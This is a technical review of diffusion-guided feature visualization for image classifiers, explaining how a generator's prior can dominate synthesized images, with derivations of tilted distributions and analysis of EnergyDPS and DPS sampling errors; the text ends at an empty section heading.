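# Prior dominance in diffusion-guided feature visualization of large image classifiers

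## What a diffusion-guided visualization is and why its content is ambiguous

A diffusion-guided feature visualization is a synthetic image that shows what a chosen part of a vision model responds to. Researchers make one by steering a diffusion model, a type of pretrained image generator, toward images that strongly activate the chosen part. The result looks like a photograph and is much easier to read than the noisy patterns that earlier methods produced. But the generator has learned from a very large collection of pictures how scenes fit together, and it fills in details whether or not the vision model responds to them. A viewer cannot tell by looking which details reflect the vision model and which the generator would have drawn anyway.

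Most of the vision models in this literature are image classifiers, which are networks that take an image and return a score for each class on a fixed list. The list is usually the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs.

### Units and activations

A unit is anything in a vision model whose response to an image is a single number, called the unit's activation. Researchers use the terms for units loosely. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) uses "neuron", "cell", "unit" and "feature" interchangeably, and *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) uses "neurons" for both internal neurons and class outputs.

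The kind of unit matters in practice. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) distinguishes a neuron, which covers one position in the image, from a channel, which repeats the same detector at every position. A channel produces a map of responses, which has to be reduced to one number. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) adds 0.3 times the map's largest value to 0.7 times the average of its positive part, because the largest value alone gave less stable results. A class output can be either a raw score or a probability that also depends on the scores of all the other classes. Olah and colleagues got better-looking images from raw scores. The standard explanation is that the easiest way to raise one class's probability is often to lower the other classes' scores.

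Single neurons can respond to several unrelated things. For example, one neuron in *Feature Visualization* responds to two types of animal face and to car bodies. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are meant to find units that respond to fewer unrelated things. An SAE is a second network that represents one layer's activations as a few active components from a long list, then rebuilds the activations from those components. Each component on the list is an SAE feature, and its strength on an image is an activation like any other. Zhou and colleagues worked on a layer with 768 numbers at each of 256 image positions. Their SAE variant kept the 64 largest components at each position, and they trained it until it explained 85% of the layer's variance.

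The simplest way to learn what a unit responds to is to search a dataset for natural exemplars, real images that activate it strongly. These are often ambiguous. If a picture of a bird on a branch activates a unit, the bird, the branch or the combination could be responsible. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) measured this difficulty on 1,000 SAE features in *From Activation to Intervention*. They showed an AI model a feature's top exemplars, with the active regions marked, and asked it which of two new images activated the feature more. On bird photographs, the model was right 66.3% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The test was hard because the image pairs were deliberately similar, but the result shows why researchers want to synthesize images as well as collect them.

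### Activation maximization

The basic method of synthesis is activation maximization. It starts from an image of random noise and works out, for every pixel, which small change would raise the unit's activation. Together these changes form the gradient. The method takes a small step along the gradient and repeats:

x_new = x + ε ∇a(x)

Here x is the image, a(x) is the unit's activation, and ε is the step size. The procedure resembles training a neural network, except that the weights stay fixed and the image changes.

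Optimizing an image to excite a unit does not produce a readable picture without further constraints. Nguyen and colleagues show an image optimized for a classifier's "bell pepper" output. It excites the unit strongly and the classifier labels it a bell pepper, but a person sees only fine-grained noise. The space of possible images is vast, and most images that excite a given unit don't look like anything recognizable. They are closely related to adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes that flip a classifier's decision. Olah and colleagues trace part of the noise to layers that skip or pool pixels, which create checkerboard patterns in the gradient, but they add that nobody fully understands the effect.

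The field has advanced largely by adding constraints to suppress this noise. Erhan and colleagues introduced the core idea in 2009 with almost no constraints. By 2015 researchers were penalizing differences between neighbouring pixels, blurring the image between steps, and shifting it at random so that only robust patterns survived. These hand-made regularizers improved colours and textures but not overall structure, so a "bell pepper" image might contain several scattered pieces of pepper but no whole one.

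*Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2016) replaced the hand-made rules with a learned generator. The method searched over the generator's input code instead of over pixels, so it could only produce images the generator could draw. The pictures became far more realistic, and the paper also used specially trained classifiers to test whether they showed what the neurons prefer "or what the prior prefers". A year later Olah and colleagues placed all these methods on a spectrum from weak constraints, which give noise, to strong constraints, which give realistic images. Those realistic images may mislead, because things that merely occur together in photographs also occur together in the visualization.

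Diffusion models entered this line of work around 2022, when *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues) used one to alter photographs until an ImageNet classifier's prediction changed. *Brain Diffusion for Visual Exploration* (2023) applied the idea to neuroscience, replacing the classifier with a model that predicts a brain region's activity. By 2026, Zhou and colleagues were applying it to sparse autoencoder (SAE) features.

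### How a diffusion model works and how a unit steers it

A diffusion model learns by undoing damage. During training, software mixes a real image x₀ with random noise n at many different levels t:

xₜ = √ᾱₜ x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) n

The number ᾱₜ falls from nearly 1, where the image is almost clean, to nearly 0, where only noise remains. A network sees the mixture xₜ and learns to predict the noise in it. To generate a new image, the sampler (the procedure that runs the model) goes the other way:

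1. It starts from pure random noise.
2. The network predicts the noise in the current image. Subtracting that noise and rescaling gives an estimate of the finished picture, x̂₀.
3. The sampler combines this estimate with the current image to get a slightly less noisy one, often adding a little fresh noise.
4. It repeats the last two steps until no noise is left, which can take hundreds of rounds.

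The prior is the distribution of images this process produces when no unit influences it. An unguided sample is a single image from the prior. For a fair comparison, the unguided sample should have the same random seed as the visualization and, if the generator takes text, the same prompt.

Guidance adds one operation to each round. In the version of Zhou and colleagues, the vision model receives the estimate x̂₀ and returns the unit's activation. The sampler then computes how the noisy image would have to change for that activation to rise, and adds the change to the next image:

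xₜ₋₁ = (ordinary next image) + ζₜ β ∇a(x̂₀)

ζₜ is a step size and β is the guidance strength, the weight of the unit against the prior. The estimate is necessary because most vision models never saw heavily noised images in training. In the ideal case, guidance draws images from the tilted distribution, which is the prior reweighted by exp(β × activation).

Some methods change the inputs to the denoising rounds but not the rounds themselves. *DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023) uses a sampler that adds no fresh noise, so the starting noise and the text inputs fully determine the final image. It then adjusts those inputs by gradient ascent until the image excites the unit. Carnemolla and colleagues optimize only a text prompt, which limits the result to images that some prompt can produce.

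### Four sources of content

A visualization of one neuron in a classifier might show a beach, with wet sand in front, a line of surf, blue sky and a palm tree on the left. This content could have come from four sources, so the image alone isn't enough to call this a "beach neuron".

The unit may be responsible for only part of the image, perhaps just the sand. In *DiG-IN*, Augustin and colleagues describe a similar real case, a neuron that contributes to the class "fiddler crab". Starting from a photograph of a crab, they raised the neuron's activation, and the sandy background grew stronger. When they lowered the activation, the sand disappeared. The crab hardly changed in either case, so the neuron responds to sand.

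The prior may be responsible for the sea and the sky. Photographs of sand often include both, so a generator guided toward sand will tend to draw the rest of the beach. This weakens an inference Nguyen and colleagues made in 2016, that grass in an image synthesized for the "lawn mower" unit should make us more confident that the unit responds to grass. The inference is sound only if the generator would not have put grass under a lawn mower on its own. The classifier also learned from photographs and may well have picked up the same association. In that case the unit and the prior both favour grass, and we cannot separate their effects by looking at the image.

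The starting noise or the prompt may account for the palm tree and the position of the horizon, and a prompt can contribute much more. *DiG-IN* chooses its prompt by having a vision-language model list the objects in the training images that most activate the neuron, generating photographs of each object, and keeping the prompt whose images give the highest activation. If the prompt chosen for our neuron included "beach", the prompt supplied the beach before optimization began. A similar thing can happen without text. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026), which visualizes features inside a diffusion model, starts its optimization from an image already steered toward the feature.

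The remaining possibility is that the content is an artefact of the sampler, such as repeated textures, oversaturated patches, or content from an auxiliary network, which is easy to overlook. For their 2022 method, Augustin and colleagues chose a generator with no knowledge of class labels, so that all class-specific content would come from the classifier under study. Guidance from ordinary classifiers produced hardly any visible change, so they added a second classifier, trained to resist adversarial examples, and used its gradient instead. When that gradient pointed too far away from the first classifier's, they projected it back to within a fixed angle of the first classifier's gradient. *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) later tested the method on a classifier with random weights and found that the second classifier still supplied meaningful directions, even though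 the classifier under study had learned nothing.

### Prior dominance

Prior dominance occurs when the generator determines most of a visualization's content, so that a different unit would have produced much the same image. If a neuron's visualization shows a beach, we can test for prior dominance by substituting an unrelated neuron and rerunning the sampler with the same generator, seed, prompt and guidance strength. Another beach would mean the first image was poor evidence about the original neuron, while a different scene, such as a bookshelf, would mean the neuron made a difference, even though the generator supplied the details.

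The word "unrelated" is needed because similar units should give similar images. In *DiG-IN*, Augustin and colleagues visualized four neurons that all respond to some kind of water. The images share a theme, yet each neuron responded strongly to its own images but not to those of the other three. Prior dominance is also a matter of degree, and it can affect the background of an image more than its main object.

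A unit's achieved activation, its value on the finished image, can be high even when the visible content does not explain it. In one example from Augustin and colleagues, guidance by an ordinary classifier altered a photograph of a ladybird with hardly any visible change, yet the classifier classified the result as a weevil with 99% confidence.

Researchers disagree about how much of this is a defect. Zhou and colleagues argue that natural images are the right reference because people can read them and the vision model was built for them. They accept that images too close to the prior become generic and stop reflecting the feature, and that a natural-image prior may hide evidence that the model uses but that looks unnatural. Gu and colleagues are warier and write that the repeated denoising "adds uncertainty in the faithfulness" of the result. They change a feature's strength inside the vision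 model and use a trained decoder to turn the altered activations back into an image. This avoids the long sampling process, though the decoder has also learned what images look like.

Some of the best recent evidence, including the main experiments of both these groups, concerns DINOv3, a self-supervised backbone (a general-purpose network trained on images without labels). DINOv3 is not strictly a classifier, because it has no class outputs unless someone trains a classifying layer on top. Results on its SAE features are a reasonable guide to the internal units of classifiers, but a weaker one to class outputs, which usually have names that can be used in a text prompt.

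The evidence on prior dominance is of seven kinds, suited to different questions:

- theory of the ideal case: how far must images move from the prior to reach a given activation?
- analysis of real samplers: does guidance, as people actually run it, produce the images that the theory describes?
- sweeps of guidance strength: what changes in the image as the unit's weight increases?
- replacement of the generator or the classifier: which content stays when only one of them changes?
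- comparison with unguided samples and natural exemplars: what did the unit add to the picture, and do real images that excite it show the same thing?
- comparison with methods that use no learned image model: does the content still appear when there is no generator to supply it?
- tests of whether different units yield distinguishable images: can a person or a program match a visualization to its unit?

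## The ideal trade-off between realism and activation

Guidance should produce images that activate the unit strongly but stay close to what the generator draws without the unit, and these aims conflict. Once we choose a measure of closeness and a required level of activation, probability theory gives an exact solution, and Zhou and colleagues built their method on it. The solution is an ideal because it assumes a sampler that draws from exactly the right distribution, which their sampler, EnergyDPS, does only approximately. It is still the best place to start, because improving the sampler won't remove any content that the prior supplies in the ideal case.

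### Measuring distance from the prior

Let p(x) be the probability of an image x under the prior, and q(x) its probability under guidance. Zhou and colleagues measure the distance between the two distributions with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(q‖p) = average of log(q(x) / p(x)) over images drawn from q

The ratio q(x)/p(x) is how many times as often the generator produces image x with guidance as without it. If guidance changes nothing, the ratio is 1 for every image, so its logarithm and the divergence are both 0. If guidance confines the generator to a fifth of its usual output without changing the relative frequencies of the images in that fifth, each remaining image becomes five times as common, and the divergence is log 5, or about 1.61 in natural logarithms. The divergence is infinite if guidance ever produces an image that the generator never would on its own.

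A small divergence therefore means that the generator would have produced the guided images fairly often without guidance. Visual similarity does not guarantee a small divergence, because a photograph with a faint adversarial pattern looks the same as the original but may have almost no probability under the prior.

### Deriving the tilted distribution

Suppose we require a mean activation of at least m. Many distributions of images meet this requirement, and we want the one with the smallest KL divergence from the prior. The answer is the tilted distribution:

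q_β(x) = p(x) exp(β a(x)) / Z(β)

As before, a(x) is the unit's activation and β is the guidance strength. Z(β) is the average of exp(β a(x)) over the prior, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Textbooks usually derive this formula with Lagrange multipliers, a calculus technique for optimizing under constraints. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, gives a shorter proof. It needs only the fact that a KL divergence is never negative, and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. For our problem it runs as follows:

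1. By the formula above, log(q_β(x)/p(x)) = β a(x) − log Z(β) for every image.
2. Take any distribution q that meets the requirement. Its log-ratio to the prior splits into two parts: log(q/p) = log(q/q_β) + log(q_β/p).
3. Averaging both parts over images drawn from q gives KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖q_β) + β × (mean activation under q) − log Z(β).
4. The mean activation under q is at least m, so KL(q‖p) is at least KL(q‖q_β) + βm − log Z(β).
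5. If we choose β so that q_β has a mean activation of exactly m, then q_β itself lies at distance βm − log Z(β) from the prior. Any other q lies further away, by at least KL(q‖q_β).

The required activation m thus determines β. Zhou and colleagues point out that the mean activation rises with β at a rate equal to the variance of the activation under q_β. More guidance therefore raises the mean as long as the images still differ in activation, so a simple numerical search can find the right β. β is 0 if the prior already meets the requirement, and no β is sufficient if m is higher than any image can reach.

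At strength β, raising the mean activation by a small amount increases the KL divergence by β times that amount. The same gain in activation therefore adds little divergence when β is small and steadily more as β grows. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026), a paper on steering generative models toward a reward, describes the same result as a curve that the tilted distributions trace as β varies, which gives the best possible trade-off between reward and distance from the original model.

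The formula is much older than diffusion models. Dymetman traces it from the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics through control theory to the fine-tuning of language models, where researchers "largely rediscovered" it. Notation varies, so values of β from different sources may not be directly comparable. Dymetman uses β for the weight on the KL divergence, so a larger β there means weaker guidance.

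In feature visualization, Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, sampled images from the product of an image prior and a classifier's probability for a class. This is the tilted distribution with β = 1 and the logarithm of the class probability as the activation. Each sampling step moved the image toward a more generic picture and toward higher confidence in the class, and added a little noise. They found that separate step sizes for the two movements worked better than a single one, so in effect they tuned the balance between prior and classifier by hand. *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks* (2018) also used an explicit natural-image prior, whose weight the researchers chose by looking at the resulting images. Deriving β from a required activation removes this guesswork, although someone still has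 to choose the activation.

### A worked example with three kinds of image

In a hypothetical example, a generator draws desert dunes 1% of the time, beaches 20% of the time, and scenes without sand the remaining 79%. The unit responds to sand, with an activation of 3 for dunes, 2 for beaches and 0 for everything else.

At β = 1, the formula multiplies the share of dunes by e³, or about 20.1, and the share of beaches by e², or about 7.4. It leaves the share of other scenes unchanged. The resulting weights are 0.20, 1.48 and 0.79. Dividing each by their sum, 2.47, gives the shares in the second row of the table.

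| Guidance strength β | Dunes | Beaches | Other scenes | Mean activation | KL from the prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the prior) | 1% | 20% | 79% | 0.43 | 0 |
| 1 | 8% | 60% | 32% | 1.44 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 50% | 50% | 0.5% | 2.49 | 2.38 |
| 5 | 88% | 12% | 0% | 2.88 | 3.88 |

Dunes activate the unit most, but at a guidance strength of β = 1, beaches outnumber them by more than seven to one. Without guidance, the generator draws beaches 20 times as often as dunes. The activation for dunes is higher by only 1, which multiplies their share relative to beaches by e^β. Beaches therefore remain more common until e^β reaches 20, at β = ln 20, or about 3.0. A viewer who looked at a few images made at β = 1 would probably call this a beach unit and might assume that it responds to the sea.

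By the same rule, the rarer of any two images overtakes the more common one in probability when β times its advantage in activation exceeds the logarithm of how many times rarer it is. The images people see at a given strength therefore depend on the generator's prior as well as on the unit, and the impression they give of the unit can change as the strength rises. Zhou and colleagues report one DINOv3 feature whose images changed from tennis courts to tennis balls at higher activations.

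Tilting reaches a given mean activation with the smallest possible KL divergence from the prior. Suppose we require a mean of 2. Drawing only beaches would achieve it with a divergence of 1.61, while the tilted distribution with β of about 1.69 achieves it with a divergence of 1.27. The tilted distribution consists of 19% dunes, 71% beaches and 10% other scenes, so it keeps more of the prior's variety.

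The last rows of the table show that further gains in activation require increasingly large increases in divergence. Raising β from 0 to 1 increases the mean activation by about 1.0 and the divergence by 0.54, while raising it from 3 to 5 increases the mean activation by only 0.4 and the divergence by 1.5. At very high β, almost every image is a dune, and the mean activation approaches 3 but cannot exceed it. *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models* (2026) describes the same trade-off in general terms: a small β preserves the original distribution, while a large one reduces diversity and risks collapse onto a few outputs.

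### A unit that responds to one direction

Real images don't fall into three kinds, so a continuous example is useful too. Suppose each image is described by a long list of independent numbers, each drawn from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The unit's activation is the first number, x₁, which we can think of as the amount of sand. *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment* (2026) calls the resulting distribution a linear tilt and treats it as the most basic case.

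The prior for x₁ is proportional to exp(−x₁²/2). Multiplying it by exp(βx₁) and completing the square gives

exp(−x₁²/2) × exp(βx₁) = exp(β²/2) × exp(−(x₁ − β)²/2)

This is the same bell curve for the amount of sand, but guidance has moved its centre from 0 to β without changing its spread. The KL divergence from the prior is β²/2. All the other numbers keep the distributions they had under the prior.

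When the list is long, a visualization can depend more on the random seed than on the unit it is meant to show. Suppose the list contains 10,000 numbers and β is 5. An unguided generator would reach an activation of 5 about once in 3.5 million images, so the unit's response is extreme, but guidance has changed only one of the 10,000 numbers. If we reuse the same seed and guide toward another unit, which responds to a different number in the list, the distance between the two visualizations is about 7. The distance between two unguided samples made from different seeds is typically about 141, or 20 times as large.

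So an image can achieve a very high activation even when the prior dominates almost completely. The calculation doesn't show how often this happens with real classifiers. One number in a generator may control something as visible as the type of scene, and people notice some differences far more than others.

Independence is the least realistic part of this example, because photographs with more sand tend to contain more sea. If the prior gives the two amounts a correlation of 0.8, guidance with β = 2 raises the amount of sand by 2 and the amount of sea by 1.6, even though the unit doesn't respond to sea.

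Both examples follow from the general rule that guidance changes only how often each level of activation occurs. The tilt multiplies the probability of every image that gives the unit an activation of exactly 2 by the same factor, exp(2β)/Z(β), so the probabilities of these images relative to one another stay the same. This holds at every other level of activation too. At any guidance strength, the prior therefore determines whatever the unit does not respond to.

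Content can also become more common as β rises even if it has no effect on the unit. Suppose one dune picture in ten contains a camel, and the camel doesn't change the activation. One guided dune picture in ten will then contain a camel at every guidance strength. But dunes make up 1% of the prior and 88% of the images at β = 5, so the share of all images with a camel rises from 0.1% to almost 9%. Someone who saw only this increase might conclude that the unit detects camels.

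Searching for a single best image gives a different result from sampling. In the example with independent numbers, the image that best combines prior probability with activation has β units of sand and a value of exactly 0 for everything else. It looks average in every respect that doesn't affect the unit, whereas a sample has random detail throughout. Zhou and colleagues argue for sampling because, in many dimensions, the most probable point is very unlike a typical image. They show that a random draw of d such numbers has a probability of at most exp(−9d/64) of falling within half the typical distance from the centre. For 1,000 numbers, that is less than 1 in 10⁶¹. This is a good reason to sample if the aim is a natural-looking picture, but the random detail is a drawback when isolating what the unit contributes, because averaging it out takes many samples.

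### Soft requirements and hard thresholds

The tilted distribution satisfies what Zhou and colleagues call a soft constraint. The average activation has to reach m, but individual images may fall below m if others exceed it enough to compensate. A hard constraint requires every image to exceed a threshold. The distribution closest to the prior under this constraint is the prior with the images at or below the threshold removed, and its KL divergence from the prior is −log of the share that remains. Searching a dataset for natural exemplars is much like this, with the dataset in place of the generator.

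In the sand example, a threshold of 1 removes the scenes without sand and keeps dunes and beaches in their original ratio of 1 to 20. The result is about 5% dunes and 95% beaches, with a mean activation of 2.05 and a KL divergence of 1.56. The tilted distribution with the same mean contains 21% dunes, 71% beaches and 8% other scenes, and its KL divergence is lower, at 1.35. Dunes activate the unit more strongly than beaches, but this doesn't increase their share under the hard threshold, which weights all passing images by the prior alone.

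Zhou and colleagues call a related problem boundary bias. High activations are usually rarer than moderate ones, so most of the images that pass a threshold only just pass it. The exemplars may then show the minimum needed to reach the threshold, and a small change in the threshold can replace many of them. Tilting reduces the effect by giving more weight to higher activations.

The soft constraint also has a weakness, which is that it allows images that do not activate the unit at all. In the sand example, these make up 8% of the images from the tilted distribution, so a set of four has more than a one in four chance of including at least one. Viewers need either a larger set or the activation printed beside each image.

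Zhou and colleagues prove that, at the same mean activation, the tilted distribution is at least as close to the prior in KL divergence as the hard-threshold distribution, because it is by definition the closest distribution with that mean. To see whether the advantage extends to another measure, they ran a small experiment with a known prior made up of four round clusters of points in a plane, centred on (±2, ±2). The activation depended only on a point's direction from the origin, and was 0 toward the upper-right cluster, 4 toward its two neighbours and 8 toward the opposite cluster. The prior's mean activation was therefore 4. They adjusted the threshold and β to give both distributions mean activations of 5, 6 and 7 in turn.

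They then measured the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. They also measured how far each distribution moved when the target mean rose by 0.08.

| Mean activation | Distance from prior, soft | Distance from prior, hard | Change for a 0.08 rise, soft | Change for a 0.08 rise, hard |
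|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.150 | 0.203 | 0.013 | 0.017 |
| 6 | 0.314 | 0.418 | 0.015 | 0.032 |
| 7 | 0.510 | 0.620 | 0.019 | 0.035 |

The soft constraint stayed closer to the prior at all three levels. Although a theorem guarantees the result for KL divergence, none guarantees this ordering, so it is an observation about one artificial case. The choice of constraint also mattered less in this experiment than the target activation. Raising the target mean from 5 to 7 more than tripled the distance from the prior under either constraint.

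The evidence on stability is stronger because it includes a proof for at least one standard case. Zhou and colleagues show that when the activation is normally distributed, a small rise in its mean moves the hard-threshold distribution at least three times as far as the tilted one in total variation. This holds for any threshold at or above the prior's mean, and the gap widens as the threshold rises. Strong natural exemplars come from high thresholds, where the gap is widest, so a set of them can be a fragile guide to what a unit detects.

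### Natural images as the standard of interpretability

The tilted distribution is provably the closest to the prior in KL divergence. Zhou and colleagues treat this divergence from natural images as a measure of interpretability. Others could choose a different measure, since the proof doesn't show that closeness to the prior makes an explanation good.

The KL divergence is itself part of the choice. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* points out that the target distribution depends on the type of regularizer as well as on the reward, the reference model and the regularization strength. If we reverse the divergence, so that it averages over the prior instead of over q, the best weights change from exponential to 1/(c − k a(x)), where c and k are constants. But an image's weight still depends only on its activation, so the prior determines the relative probabilities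 of images with the same activation, as before.

Weakening the prior directly is a more drastic change. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* describes a version that raises the prior's probabilities to a power α before tilting them. With α = 0 the prior has no influence, and with a very large α only its most likely output remains. If we apply α = ½ to the shares in the sand example, the 20-fold advantage of beaches over dunes shrinks to about 4.5, and dunes overtake beaches at β = 1.5 instead of 3. This version also changes the proportions among images with equal activation, so when α is below 1, rare details become more common whether or not the unit responds to them.

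The choice of reference distribution matters more. Zhou and colleagues stress that people must be able to understand the reference, and that realism is not the goal in itself. In seismology, for example, full-waveform inversion reconstructs maps of underground structure from recorded waves. They suggest placing the prior over these maps, because few people could interpret a realistic waveform. For vision models they use natural images, though they concede that this prior can hide evidence that looks unnatural.

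The sand example shows how this can happen if we add a fourth kind of image, a uniform grainy texture that fills the frame. The generator draws it once in a billion images, but it gives the unit an activation of 6, twice as much as any dune. At β = 3 the texture makes up 0.04% of the guided images, so a researcher looking at 100 of them would almost certainly miss it. At β = 5 it makes up 22%. If the generator never draws the texture at all, no guidance strength will make it appear.

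Whether the texture should appear depends on what the visualization is for. In work on generative models, *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models* lists reward hacking, in which a model produces outputs that score well but aren't what people wanted, among the risks of a large β. The texture would be a failure in that setting. A researcher studying the unit may want to know about the texture, because it suggests that the unit responds to dunes only because they are grainy. It would matter less to someone studying how the classifier behaves on ordinary photographs, where the texture rarely occurs.

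In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues gave a reason for the opposite choice, arguing that optimizing an image separates what causes a unit's response from what merely occurs alongside it. The sand and sea example supports this in a simple case. Gradient ascent on the activation alone would increase the sand and leave the sea unchanged, while the tilted distribution brings in the sea because the prior links the two. In a real classifier, however, optimizing without the prior produces unreadable noise. The tilted distribution is therefore good for showing what natural images that excite a unit look like, but poor for showing which parts of those images excite it.

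## How practical guidance departs from the ideal

We could sample from the tilted distribution by generating unguided images and keeping each one with a probability that rises with its activation. This would be far too slow, because images that strongly excite a unit are rare under the prior. Practical methods instead steer the generator at every denoising step, though they can only approximate the quantity that exact steering requires.

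### The correction that exact sampling requires

A diffusion sampler passes through a long series of noisy images, so it needs the right distribution at every noise level and not only at the end. Let pₜ be the distribution of noisy images that results from adding noise at level t to images from the prior, and let qₜ be the same for images from the tilted distribution. The pretrained network supplies the score of pₜ, written ∇ log pₜ, which is the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable under the prior. Guidance needs the score of qₜ:

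∇ log qₜ(xₜ) = ∇ log pₜ(xₜ) + ∇ log (qₜ(xₜ) / pₜ(xₜ))

Zhou and colleagues prove that a sampler with this extra term produces exactly the tilted distribution if it starts from the right noise and takes infinitely small steps. However, the density ratio qₜ/pₜ is hard to compute. By Bayes' rule, it equals the average of exp(β × activation) over all the clean images that could have produced xₜ, divided by the constant Z(β). To estimate that average, the software would have to denoise xₜ many times in different ways, measure the activation of each result, and repeat this at every step.

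Another option, contrastive energy prediction, is to train an extra network that predicts the ratio from the noisy image. Zhou and colleagues reject it for feature visualization because every unit and every guidance strength would need its own network, and an SAE can have thousands of features.

The ratio is easy to obtain in one case, when the activation is the logarithm of a class probability and β is 1. The average is then the probability of the class given the noisy image, which a classifier trained on noisy images estimates directly. *Generative Models* (2026), a textbook, notes that this form of guidance is a heuristic at any other weight. Hidden units usually lack even this exact case, because nobody has trained a network to predict their activations from noisy images.

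### The EnergyDPS update

EnergyDPS, the sampler that Zhou and colleagues built, replaces the average over possible clean images with a single estimated image. It adapts Diffusion Posterior Sampling (DPS), a 2023 method for restoring damaged photographs. DPS steers the generator toward images that agree with a measurement, such as a blurred copy of the original. EnergyDPS steers it toward a high activation. Each round is a guided denoising step of the kind already described, and three operations matter here:

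1. The sampler estimates the clean image from the noisy image xₜ and the network's score for it, û: x̂₀ = (xₜ + (1 − ᾱₜ) û) / √ᾱₜ.
2. The vision model returns the unit's activation on x̂₀.
3. The software computes the gradient of this activation with respect to xₜ, multiplies it by ζₜβ, and adds the result to the ordinary next image.

Zhou and colleagues used a generator trained on ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels. Producing one image took 96 seconds on an H100 graphics processor, twice as long as with a method that optimizes the image directly.

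The gradient in the last operation passes back through the vision model and then through the generator's network, so the prior shapes the guidance as well as the ordinary denoising. Burns and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *When, why, and how do diffusion posterior samplers fail?*, give the formula for DPS, and the same algebra applies here:

gradient with respect to xₜ = (√ᾱₜ / (1 − ᾱₜ)) × Cₜ × gradient with respect to x̂₀

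Cₜ is the covariance of the clean images that could have produced xₜ. It describes which pixels still vary among those images and which vary together. If the images with more sand also have more sea, multiplying the gradient by Cₜ adds a push toward sea, so sea appears along with sand during sampling. The covariance also limits guidance late in sampling, when the possible clean images differ only in fine detail and the gradient can change little else.

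The guidance strength in EnergyDPS is also not exactly the β of the ideal formula. They match only if the step size ζₜ takes a particular value at each step, set by the noise schedule. Zhou and colleagues take their step sizes from DPS, where users have to tune them for each problem, as Burns and Fridovich-Keil note. A run with a nominal β of 3 may therefore behave like a tilt of a different strength, and that strength may change during the run.

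### What the plug-in estimate gets wrong

A plug-in estimate uses the activation of one estimated image in place of the average. In the simplest case, a unit that responds to one normally distributed number, the plug-in gradient is exact because the spread of possible clean images does not depend on the noisy image. Errors appear when the possible clean images fall into distinct kinds, as photographs usually do, or when the unit's response is nonlinear, as it usually is in neural networks.

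Suppose a noisy image could turn out to be either a beach, with an activation of 2, or a forest, with an activation of 0, and β is 3. The estimate x̂₀ is a blend of the two, weighted by their probabilities. For simplicity, assume the unit responds to the blend in proportion to the beach's share. The table shows how strongly each version of guidance pushes toward the beach, measured as the rise in the logarithm of the density ratio per unit of beach probability.

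| Current probability of the beach | Exact push | Plug-in push |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 | 6 |
| 10% | 9.8 | 6 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 6 |
| 90% | 1.1 | 6 |

The plug-in push is much too weak while the beach is still unlikely, which favours the prior when the scene is still undecided. Once the beach is the likely outcome, the push is several times too strong and works to drive activation higher even though the scene is already settled.

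Real units may do worse than this, because the blend is a blurred picture unlike anything in the vision model's training data. A unit that detects sand grains may not respond to the blur at all, leaving no useful gradient to follow. *Diffusion Models Generate Images Like Painters* (2023) describes generation as "outline first, details later", so by the time x̂₀ is sharp enough for the unit to respond reliably, the generator may already have fixed the layout. Stronger guidance is not a simple remedy, because in the same paper it made the early path of the image oscillate with some samplers. However, those experiments used classifier-free guidance, which steers with the generator's own predictions.

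Burns and Fridovich-Keil measured the errors of DPS directly. They used a finite set of examples as the prior, which gives a formula for the exact distribution at every noise level, and compared that distribution with the output of several samplers on small artificial problems. DPS samples had the wrong spread at intermediate steps, even in cases where their final average was accurate. On harder problems, DPS gave the wrong weights to different kinds of solution, missed some entirely, or produced samples common under the prior but inconsistent with the measurement. Because they used the true score of the prior, a better-trained generator would not have removed these errors.

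Zhou and colleagues tested EnergyDPS on their artificial prior of four clusters, again with the true score. At each of three target activations, its samples were closer to the prior than those from retrieval or regularized optimization. We would expect this if EnergyDPS approximates the tilted distribution, but it is a weak test of accuracy because the comparison measured distance from the prior, not from the tilted distribution, and the regularizer in the optimization method merely favoured one direction in the plane.

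### Sampling or seeking a mode

Xu, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Diffusion Posterior Sampling* that DPS behaves more like a search for the most probable image than like sampling. They used it to restore ImageNet photographs shrunk by a factor of eight, and used StableSR, a diffusion model trained for this task, as their reference.

At almost every setting, DPS's score was further from StableSR's than the unguided score was. A valid score averages zero over its own distribution. At the first step, the average was about 0.4 for both StableSR and the unguided model, but 5.9 for DPS at the only step size that gave good pictures. Smaller step sizes brought the average back to about 0.4 but ruined the restorations. Fifty DPS restorations of one photograph also varied much less than fifty from StableSR. When Xu and colleagues changed the method to maximize probability explicitly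 at each step, the results improved, which fits their interpretation.

*Local MAP Sampling for Diffusion Models* (2025) argues instead that DPS follows the average of the clean images that fit the measurement, while a true mode-seeking method follows the most probable one. The two coincide when those images are normally distributed and generally differ otherwise. Experiments by Burns and Fridovich-Keil suggest that the behavior of DPS depends on the step size. With a small step size the prior has too much weight, and with a very large one DPS can collapse onto a single kind of solution, sometimes a wrong one.

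So DPS is neither an exact sampler nor simply a mode-seeker. In visualization, how much the images vary is therefore poor evidence about the unit. If ten seeds all give close-ups of sand, the unit may be selective, or the sampler may have failed to produce other scenes that activate it. Restoration also has a measurement to match, whereas in visualization the activation can keep rising without a natural stopping point.

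### The activation cap

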